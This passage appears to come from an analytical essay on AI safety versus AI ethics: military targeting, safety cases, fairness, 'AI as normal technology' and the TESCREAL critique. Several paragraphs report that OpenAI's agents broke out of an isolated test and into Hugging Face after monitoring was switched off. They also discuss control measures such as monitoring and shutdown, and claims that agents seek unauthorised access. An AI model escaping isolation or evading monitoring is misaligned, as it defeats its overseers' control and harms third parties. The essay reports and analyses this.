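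AI may still have made such errors harder to catch by speeding up the work. By 2024 the army's stated goal for Maven was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, each member of a twenty-person team, the size used in its exercises, would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. Baker contrasts this pace with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where a study found that shifts led by British officers worked more slowly and had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. The British also had stricter rules about what they could attack, so their slower pace may not fully explain their record.

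A system-safety remedy could be as mundane as having Maven block any fixed target whose use nobody had confirmed within a year. To use invented numbers, if 100 of the first day's 1,000 targets were out of date and each took half an hour to check, 25 analysts could clear them in two hours. The United States had been compiling its target list for decades, so a delay of hours would probably have done it little harm. Such a rule also needs staff. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report that officials involved in the review listed staffing cuts among the causes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

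Baker argues that "AI safety" and "alignment" were the wrong terms for this disaster because they led Congress and reporters to ask about Claude instead of asking who had compressed the process and who had authorised the war. Later reports of over-reliance on AI suggest that he dismissed the technology a little too quickly, but he is right that the other two questions needed asking. System safety would address only the first. It would help an army hit its intended targets, but it would not cover the decision to go to war.

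### Safety cases

AI companies have recently begun to borrow from system safety. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In 2024 Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and would review a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release.

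Leveson would probably approve of putting one agent in charge of safety, which Srinivasan and colleagues found to be a remedy for careless teams of agents.

She is less enthusiastic about safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, so she would rather have them look for ways it could cause harm. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

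The arguments Clymer and Krueger describe also mostly concern the model. A safety case for the software used at Minab would have to cover the age of the database and the number of people checking it, which Palantir could not vouch for by itself. An oil platform's operator has to satisfy a regulator who can reject its safety case, but AI companies do not yet need an American regulator to accept theirs before they release a model.

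## AI ethics and the dispute over what safety means

Whoever writes a safety case has to decide which harms it covers. Suppose a hospital program never leaks data, resists hackers and stays under its owners' control, but refers Black patients to specialists less often than equally ill white patients. The program is safe by the definition most AI companies use, and researchers in AI ethics object to that definition.

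### Harm, cause and remedy in AI ethics

The hospital program resembles real software that Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues described in *Science* in 2019. American health systems used the software to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs and used them as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

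An alignment researcher could call this Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose, since the users wanted to find illness and the software predicted cost. A researcher in AI ethics would agree and also ask why hospitals had spent less on Black patients, a disparity that would remain even if a better objective fixed the software. Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety tends to blame a badly specified objective, while AI ethics blames a social system that carries old inequities into the software.

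Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace the difference between the two fields to the dangers they began with. AI safety formed around extinction, and research on fair machine learning formed around inequality. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica brought fairness in machine learning to a wide audience by alleging that a program American courts used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants.

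The argument that followed was partly about what fairness means. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. A program flags 400 people in A, 300 of them correctly, and 160 in B, 120 of them correctly. In both groups, three quarters of its flags are correct and it flags 60 per cent of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the people in A who would not reoffend (100 of 500), compared with 5 per cent in B (40 of 800). As long as the two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three figures equal across the groups.

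Somebody therefore has to choose which errors matter most, and many researchers in AI ethics want the people who suffer the errors to have a say. They also ask whether the police simply arrest more people in group A, which would make the data on reoffending wrong. They propose auditing systems in use, giving people a right to challenge decisions, and sometimes banning a system altogether, as with facial recognition by the police. Roytburg and Miller report that engineers often complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. That is true of some of this work, but the complaint hardly applies to an audit and is no objection to a ban.

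### The argument over the word

Few politicians will oppose safety, so whoever defines it gains influence over laws and budgets. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang thinks Harris was asking whose safety the summit was about.

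Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups to cooperate under it without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety problem and proposed independent audits. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, mainly addressed mass casualties and enormous financial damage. The hospital program would have failed the Blueprint's standard but met the bill's.

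Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three definitions of AI safety and argue for the broadest, which covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They think a definition should explain what existing safety research has in common and help to reduce harm. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained them, and a definition that covers only the bomb-making instructions hides this common cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that ranks projects by how much harm each would prevent with one that automatically puts future catastrophes first. The first community could still prioritize catastrophes, but only after comparing them with other harms. They want research on catastrophes and research on other harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies not to have separate "ethics" and "safety"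 teams.

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because a community that correctly ranked projects by the harm they prevent would do best by definition, and nobody knows how to weigh a small chance of preventing an AI takeover against the benefit of auditing a welfare office. Specialists also learn things that generalists miss, which is why hospitals treat burns and infections in different departments. The case for sharing conferences and seats at policy meetings is stronger than the case for merging the teams.

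*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), a November paper co-written with Serena Oduro, examines the frameworks in which AI companies say when a model has become too dangerous to handle as before. Most set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, for cyberattacks and for loss of control, but not for discrimination. If a model disadvantaged Black housing applicants across a whole country, such a framework would not require its maker to act. The two exceptions the paper finds are NVIDIA, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The other companies could answer that housing law already forbids discrimination, whereas no law dealt with loss of control when they wrote their frameworks. But an applicant can sue only after noticing the discrimination, which is hard to detect from a single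 rejection.

Silva and Oduro draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as representing all humanity. They expected safety research to overlook harm to Black people, and used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, not counting generic catastrophes, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

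Part of this result follows from the definitions, as the paper acknowledges, because research on bias in language models normally counted as ethics. The definitions don't explain another finding. Several papers showed that filters for toxic language, which are safety measures, treat speakers of African American English unfairly, yet even these papers presented the problem as one of ethics. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

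Contrary to a common caricature of AI safety, only 28 of the safety papers in the same counts, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrusted models. Most were about interpretability, attacks on models and training methods. The share across all safety research is probably higher, because research on catastrophes often appears in reports by companies and institutes such as METR. But a typical safety paper at a conference is about a model and doesn't mention extinction or people.

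### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a different framing in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and through human institutions.

In their economic argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, the products that use it, and the slow process by which people and organisations change their habits. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned the buildings around the motors. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and dangers both arise mainly from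 use, so society has time to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety centres on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They think AI safety researchers concentrate on giving very capable machines good aims because they assume the machines will acquire power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent that by giving a program access only to the files it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and having it shut down automatically when something goes wrong. They also argue that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is writing an advertisement or a fraud, but a spam filter may catch the fraud.

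In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that research might yet show the true risk to be zero, just as better measurements can show that an asteroid will miss the Earth. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, people would stop using it long before they trusted it with anything important. They worry more about inequality, surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power, which come from people using AI for their own ends. They share these worries with AI ethics, and take their methods of control largely from system safety. They leave out military AI, so the essay does not cover the strike on Minab.

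Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had ignored AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine, such as regulation or the time that experiments take. They admitted in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to do much of what people do. That is a good criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's title. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls for urgent progress on governance and alignment, and suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though it may still be correct.

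The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economics but rejected the reassurance about risk. He thought AI's unforeseen abilities could justify extraordinary powers for governments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting the best models gains only a few months, because openly published models soon catch up. They want governments to use that time and money to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. But they concede that attackers, unlike factories, don't have to wait for organisations to change. Legal scholars have found the essay useful too, though a review on the website Jotwell points out that its case against drastic safety laws does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

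In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, so evidence could settle much of their disagreement. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments over AI companions. One guest did not dispute that such companions reduce loneliness but doubted that an artificial partner provides real connection. The dispute over what "safety" should include also seems to be more about values and definitions.

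The economic half of the normal-technology argument has held up fairly well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen an unremarkable 2.1 per cent in a year, although AI had become far more capable. AI's limited reliability may be part of the reason. Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined other researchers in proposing to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

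Later evidence is less favorable to their prediction that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result does not strictly contradict the prediction, because the essay had already said that people often give to charity willingly.

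The break-in at Hugging Face in July is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. They had written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that risks materialise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, before anyone had deployed them. However, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring, and the agents' isolation failed. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both kinds of defence, so the incident supports their remedies but undermines their confidence that companies will apply them. The footnote may turn out to be the most important sentence in the guide if AI progress begins to sustain its own acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues estimated it had not yet done in September.

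### Ubuntu

AI safety usually discusses harm to humanity, while AI ethics usually discusses harm to particular groups. Ubuntu, an ethical tradition of southern Africa, starts from relationships, as in its best-known saying that a person is a person through other people. Sabelo Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He argued that Western thinkers had treated rationality as what makes someone a person, and that AI's builders inherited this idea when they set out to copy the rational mind. On the relational view, damage to the ties between people is a harm even if every individual has consented.

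Suppose a lender in Johannesburg wants to train a credit model on phone records. Under most privacy laws, it could ask each customer for consent. But a customer's records also show who sends her money and which savings club she belongs to, and the senders and other club members haven't consented. A regulator guided by ubuntu might also require the club's consent. It might test whether the model gives lower scores to customers who support poor relatives, because such a model would give them a reason to stop. The lender could then no longer defend the model just by showing that it predicts defaults accurately.

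Similar rules exist outside AI. In 2017 the San of South Africa published a code that asks researchers to go through the San Council and to get consent from the people they study. The danger of group consent is that the leaders of a savings club, for example, might agree to something that one member hates. Requiring her consent too would protect her, but it would also make useful models slower to build.

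Such framings are certainly marginal. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 42 of 4,226 ethics papers, about 1 per cent, were mainly about decolonial or Global South perspectives. It is less clear that anyone pushed these perspectives aside. AI safety can hardly be blamed for their rarity within AI ethics, which runs its own conferences. Mhlambi's proposal came two decades after the Singularity Institute opened, so the institute's founders cannot have rejected it, though they could have looked into the much older tradition behind it. Ordinary barriers, such as visas, explain a good deal of the rarity. In 2018 Canada refused visas to many African researchers due to attend a workshop at a leading AI conference in Montreal. Relational ideas did better where governments from around the world took part. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted, includes the idea that every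 human belongs to a greater whole.

### How far apart the two fields are

People who complain that AI safety has crowded out AI ethics usually make three claims: that the fields are separate, that safety gets more money and attention, and that safety's success caused the neglect of ethics. The first claim has the best evidence.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, had a language model discard irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They then mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers. Of the collaborations they measured, 83.1 per cent were between two people from the same field. The figure would be about 50 per cent if two groups of equal size chose partners at random. Within five co-authorship links, a safety researcher could reach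 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the field labels.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled among authors, so most of this concentration would exist in any network where a few prolific people co-write with many others. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top group's share fell to zero, as it did with shuffled labels.

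The gap is also narrower than the headline figure suggests. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers counted as "mixed" because their papers contained terms from both fields. A single term from the other field was enough, so many of them may be specialists, but they do not appear to form two completely separate groups. The study measures co-authorship, which gives little information about whether researchers read work from the other field. Andrus and colleagues already called the fields "siloed" in 2021, before the surge in safety research.

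### Money and attention

Research papers on AI safety have only recently come to outnumber those on AI ethics. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when there were 1,213 on ethics. Their definition of safety excludes most work on robustness, and a broader one would make the lead larger.

Philanthropy favours safety more clearly. Safety very probably has more money than AI ethics overall, but nobody seems to have compared the two fields' total funding, so the size of the difference is unknown. *Whose Safety?* blames "political and monetary influence" for the shift towards safety but gives no amounts. In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme for work on subjects such as democracy, education and labour. It will average $100 million a year, only some of it for AI ethics, compared with Coefficient Giving's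 $351 million for safety in 2025. These figures leave out universities, which pay many ethics researchers, and AI companies, which pay many safety researchers.

### Whether one field's success caused the other's neglect

Some prominent people do rank the dangers the way critics complain about. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about surveillance and other present harms, he replied that once everyone is extinct, such issues "cease to even matter". His premise is true, but it doesn't follow that present harms should wait, because people can work on both and extinction is not certain.

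Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, and no evidence about how ministers or foundations divide a fixed budget.

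The research record does not show ethics shrinking either. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, an increase from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of all accepted papers. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from AI safety, but nobody has shown that.

Displacement is most plausible in a single organisation with a limited agenda. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the government's preparations for the 2023 summit, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Even in this case, the cause may have been the government's turn towards national security and economic growth rather than an argument about extinction. In the United States, the Trump administration, which is also unsympathetic to AI safety, used its AI plan to direct the national standards agency to remove diversity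 and misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

Companies have cut both ethics and safety work when it interfered with their plans. Google forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Microsoft laid off one of its ethics teams in 2023, and a year later OpenAI broke up the team it had created to work out how to control a superintelligence.

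## Whether the ancestry counts against the ideas

By 2023 Gebru was running her own research institute and writing a paper with Torres, a former longtermist, about why the AI industry had made artificial general intelligence (AGI) its goal. They repeatedly had to list the movements that each leading figure belonged to, and Bostrom had ties to nearly all of these movements. Torres recalls in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they invented the acronym TESCREAL to save space. It also covers cosmism, the hope of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others that humanity's successors will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.

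### The argument from eugenics

Gebru and Torres published the paper in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The seven movements form one bundle, because they share origins, members and a vision of the future.
2. Through transhumanism, the bundle descends from the eugenics of the early twentieth century.
3. The eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread within it.
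4. The bundle's ideas and money drive the race to build AGI.
5. The race therefore carries on a eugenic project. It harms marginalised groups, and companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's institute, lists the attitudes in the third premise as racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism.

The conclusion needs more support than this, since a project with disreputable founders can still turn out well. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes an engineering argument that provides some of that support. Engineers can test a program that reads chest scans by giving it chest scans, but nobody can list the right tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe" and want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. This is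 the best argument in the paper, and it doesn't depend on transhumanism's connection to eugenics.

### Evidence for the descent

Eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, according to Globaia's outline of the paper. He still held eugenic views in 1962. Seen & Unseen quotes him telling a symposium that year that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that the population's genes were getting worse.

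It is less clear that later transhumanists got their ideas from Huxley. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology points out that his 1957 essay focused on the inner life and didn't discuss space travel or reproductive technology. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who founded cryonics, adopted the word "transhuman" in 1972 without citing Huxley, although he wrote several pages about Huxley's brother Aldous. Cryonics then attracted many of the people who formed the later movement. Transhumanists now claim Huxley as a forebear, but they may have started doing so long after they formed their views.

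Torres also argues that two waves of eugenics had similar aims. The first wanted to change a population over many generations, while the second hoped to use genetic engineering and other new technologies to change people within a single generation. Some bioethicists call the second approach "liberal eugenics" because it leaves the choice to individuals. That difference is important. Letting a couple screen their embryos for a fatal disease is hardly comparable to sterilising more than 20,000 people under a eugenic law, as California did. Torres replies that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. It could, for instance if insurers refused to cover the children of parents who declined the tests, but showing that it would takes more evidence than the shared word "eugenics".

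### Evidence for the attitudes

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He added, "I like that sentence and think it is true," according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. He then used a racial slur to explain how most people would hear the statement. Torres came across the email in 2022, as Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* recounts.

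Bostrom published the email himself in *Apology for an Old Email* on 9 January 2023, because he had heard that somebody was searching the archive. He called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and recalled apologising within 24 hours of sending it. He left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement. In August 2023 an Oxford University investigation concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

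Bostrom's statement that the email did not represent his views even in 1996 is hard to reconcile with its wording. But one student's email is weak evidence about a movement that most of its present members joined decades later. A passage in his 2002 paper on existential risk is more relevant, because he published it in one of the field's founding texts. Among the possible crunches, he listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that critics have called this concern eugenicist. Huxley used the word "dysgenic" in 1962, and it is unusual enough to be good evidence of borrowing from eugenics, though not necessarily from Huxley himself. But Bostrom doubted that the danger would matter, since IQ scores had been rising and other developments would overtake such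 slow genetic change. His definition of existential risk also does not depend on this entry.

Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ that discussed differences between races. In 2023 a Microsoft team that reported "sparks" of AGI in an OpenAI model took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics had signed during the controversy over Murray's book. The definition covers abilities such as reasoning and planning, and doesn't mention race. These examples show that the attitudes exist in the bundle and that some of its vocabulary has an ugly history, but finding out how common the attitudes are would take a survey with a comparison group, such as other academics or engineers.

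Part of the evidence for the fourth premise is financial. Jaiswal's summary lists Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Andreessen among the present and former billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Gebru was also struck by an early book on AGI co-edited by Goertzel, who wanted to use the technology to create posthuman beings. But these ideas probably had more influence on who led the race to build AGI than on whether the race happened.

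### Brennan on shared premises

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym can be useful to outsiders. Andreessen wants to speed up AI development and Yudkowsky wants to stop it, yet both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The peasant would be right about the similarity, but could not use it to predict how either party would vote on taxes.

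Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. This objection to the first premise succeeds if "bundle" means a shared creed. Gebru and Torres could instead define the bundle more loosely, as a set of overlapping groups. They already grant that many people who want to build AGI don't hold these views, and Torres has said that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count. The looser definition is easier to defend, but it weakens the rest of the argument. If a rationalist can belong to the bundle while rejecting transhumanism, a transhumanist's racism is little evidence about the rationalist.

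The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* also argues that the movements' shared influence in AI is not a good reason to group them together. Democratic politics is influential among people who work in AI too, but the acronym does not include it.

Torres also fears that longtermists would sacrifice living people for a distant paradise. Brennan answers that people in these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning they refuse to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion even when they can't find the mistake in it. In Brennan's view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. People who think AI could cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and others will worry more about the climate. Brennan's answer is true of most people in the field, but it is less reassuring about the few who might accept a monstrous conclusion, and Brennan admits that nobody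 has a principled rule for when to stop following an argument.

Brennan finishes by attacking Torres's ideal society. Torres has written in favour of slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines. Torres ought to answer that question, but the answer does not affect whether the seven movements belong together. Brennan does not address the eugenics charge, and so does not challenge the second and third premises.

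### Hughes and Sennesh's reply from the left

James Hughes, who had urged transhumanists in 2002 to break with libertarianism, and Eli Sennesh answered Gebru and Torres in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes and Sennesh object that the acronym joins philosophies with incompatible tenets and that the critique works like a conspiracy theory by finding a hidden unity behind them. They also want the left to have its own futurism. They discussed the essay on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where the questions included what was wrong with "bourgeois futurism" and what could replace it.

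The charge of conspiracy thinking is unfair, because the shared donors, offices and board seats are on the public record. The objection that transhumanism is politically varied is stronger. Besides the socialist and liberal forms that Bell and Taillandier describe, the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology lists a Black transhuman liberation theology and the transgender transhumanism of the inventor Martine Rothblatt. A tradition this varied doesn't pass on one set of attitudes, so the third premise doesn't follow from the second and needs its own evidence. But Haldane and Bernal, the left's favourite ancestors, don't disprove the second premise. Both were socialists who favoured some form of eugenics, so if anything they make the descent look more direct.

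### Becker and a hostile reviewer

The science journalist Adam Becker reaches much the same conclusion as Gebru and Torres by a different argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker argues that the future Silicon Valley's billionaires want, with superintelligent servants and an ever-growing society in space, is both implausible and wrong. In Keen On America's summary, he considers fears of superintelligence science fiction and thinks language models have some value, but far less than their makers claim. He thinks most of humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions. Karpf, in *Book Review*, recommends the book as "a serious treatment of unserious ideas".

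Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who defends transhumanism, is much more critical. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), he accuses Becker of contradicting himself. If superintelligence is an impossible fantasy, Ćirković argues, nobody needs heavy regulation to stop companies from building it, just as nobody needs insurance against witches. This objection concerns the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion, because it implies that chasing an impossible machine could not do much harm. But his own example undermines it, since people who believed in witches killed tens of thousands of women and men even though there were no witches. A company that pursues an impossible superintelligence can still use up electricity, put people out of work and release faulty products.

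Ćirković has a better objection to Becker's treatment of space. Becker writes that if a huge asteroid were about to hit the Earth, people would be safer staying here than moving to the Mars base Musk wants, because everyone on Mars would die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković points out that this treats today's rough plans as the best anyone will ever make. Becker's low opinion of AI has a similar weakness. He published it over a year before OpenAI's agents organised themselves to break into Hugging Face, and it already looks dated.

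Ćirković also attributes Becker's conclusions to his supposed radical socialism, and mentions that a billionaire's foundation paid for the book. Ćirković would presumably object if a critic dismissed transhumanism because Thiel had funded some of it.

### The comparison with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful version of this comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil, and found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses in them, in which the present world is corrupt or confining, a break in history is near, and the faithful will enter a perfect world in new bodies. In the machine version, people copy their minds onto computers instead of rising from the dead. Geraci also thought such promises helped roboticists win public attention and money. Grba, in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025),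 records "the rapture of the geeks" as a mocking name for the singularity.

Gebru and Torres use the likeness to support their first premise, since all seven movements supposedly combine a hope of utopia with a fear of apocalypse. The likeness does explain why writers in this tradition often jump from extinction to paradise and say little about the mediocre futures in between. It also explains why people have given up careers for the cause, and kept their faith when early dates for the singularity passed. Silva and Oduro add that the fear of apocalypse has made members of the bundle want to build AGI first, rather than deterring them from building it. That makes sense if the members believe the same machine will bring either salvation or doom, depending on who makes it.

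The predictions' likeness to religious prophecy can't show that they are false. Astronomers correctly expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable, which is also an end of the world by fire. The comparison also fits the optimists better than the people who now warn of disaster. Kurzweil promises immortality, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect no one to be saved if things go wrong and ask governments to prevent the disaster by treaty.

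Brennan answers that atheists have tried to find meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing their talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century theological arguments about determinism and Christian hopes for a perfected world. If religious ancestry were enough to discredit an idea, it would discredit the critics' ideas as much as those of their targets.

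### The genetic fallacy and the debunking argument

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea of the benzene ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a bad reason to believe in the ring, but chemists tested the idea and found that it was right.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) applies a related distinction to AI safety. People can share the general concept of safety but hold different conceptions of it, as they do with justice. The ideas that critics call TESCREAL belong to one conception, which has its own view of AGI's place in history. Somebody who rejects that view can still want AI to be safe.

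A debunking argument is stronger than the genetic fallacy because it concerns whether the way people came to a belief had anything to do with the truth. A clock stopped at three o'clock reads three at any hour, so someone who learns that it has stopped should no longer rely on it, though it may be three o'clock. Likewise, if people would have held a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence for it.

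Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If 90 per cent of a movement's members would assert the claim whether it was true or false, hearing a member assert it multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. The reader should therefore stay at 10 per cent, however many members assert it.

Bostrom helped to popularise the claim that capable AI agents will try to gain unauthorised access. Dismissing the claim for that reason and because he once wrote a racist email would be the genetic fallacy. Thorstad's objection, that an incentive to seek power doesn't show that agents will act on it, is a proper reply because it addresses the reasoning.

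The debunking argument was a strong objection to this claim in 2008, when Omohundro presented his version. There were no capable agents to observe, and people who had spent years discussing superintelligence might well have found the claim convincing even if it was false, so their agreement was weak evidence for it. Omohundro's argument still provided some evidence, because an outsider could check its steps without trusting anyone.

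By the end of 2026 people had better grounds for the claim, because the evidence now included events that could have gone the other way. METR's investigators read what OpenAI's agents had done, and if the agents had stayed in their isolated test, there would have been no break-in to investigate. There is no comparable evidence for the much larger claim that such agents will go on to take permanent control of the world. Nearly everything observed so far would look the same whether that claim is true or false. Somebody who puts its probability at 95 per cent is relying heavily on argument and on the judgement of like-minded people, and here the movement's history is a good reason for caution.

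Debunking arguments also apply to reassuring beliefs. An investor with a fortune in AI companies has a motive to believe AI is safe whether or not it is.

The ancestry matters most for the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' interest in IQ to the first eugenicists, who wanted a scale on which to rank people. A scale devised for that purpose may be a poor guide to what machines can do, and AI systems' abilities have turned out to be far more uneven than the assumption suggested. But researchers learned this by testing the systems, and the history could only suggest which assumption to test.

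### How independent Hinton and Bengio are

The field's defenders often reply that its best-known supporters came from outside. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, did not owe their careers to the Extropians. If the reader who starts at 10 per cent hears the claim from a scientist who would assert it with a probability of 60 per cent if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false, the odds triple to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A second scientist who is equally reliable and independent of the first raises them to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. If the second is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 25 per cent.

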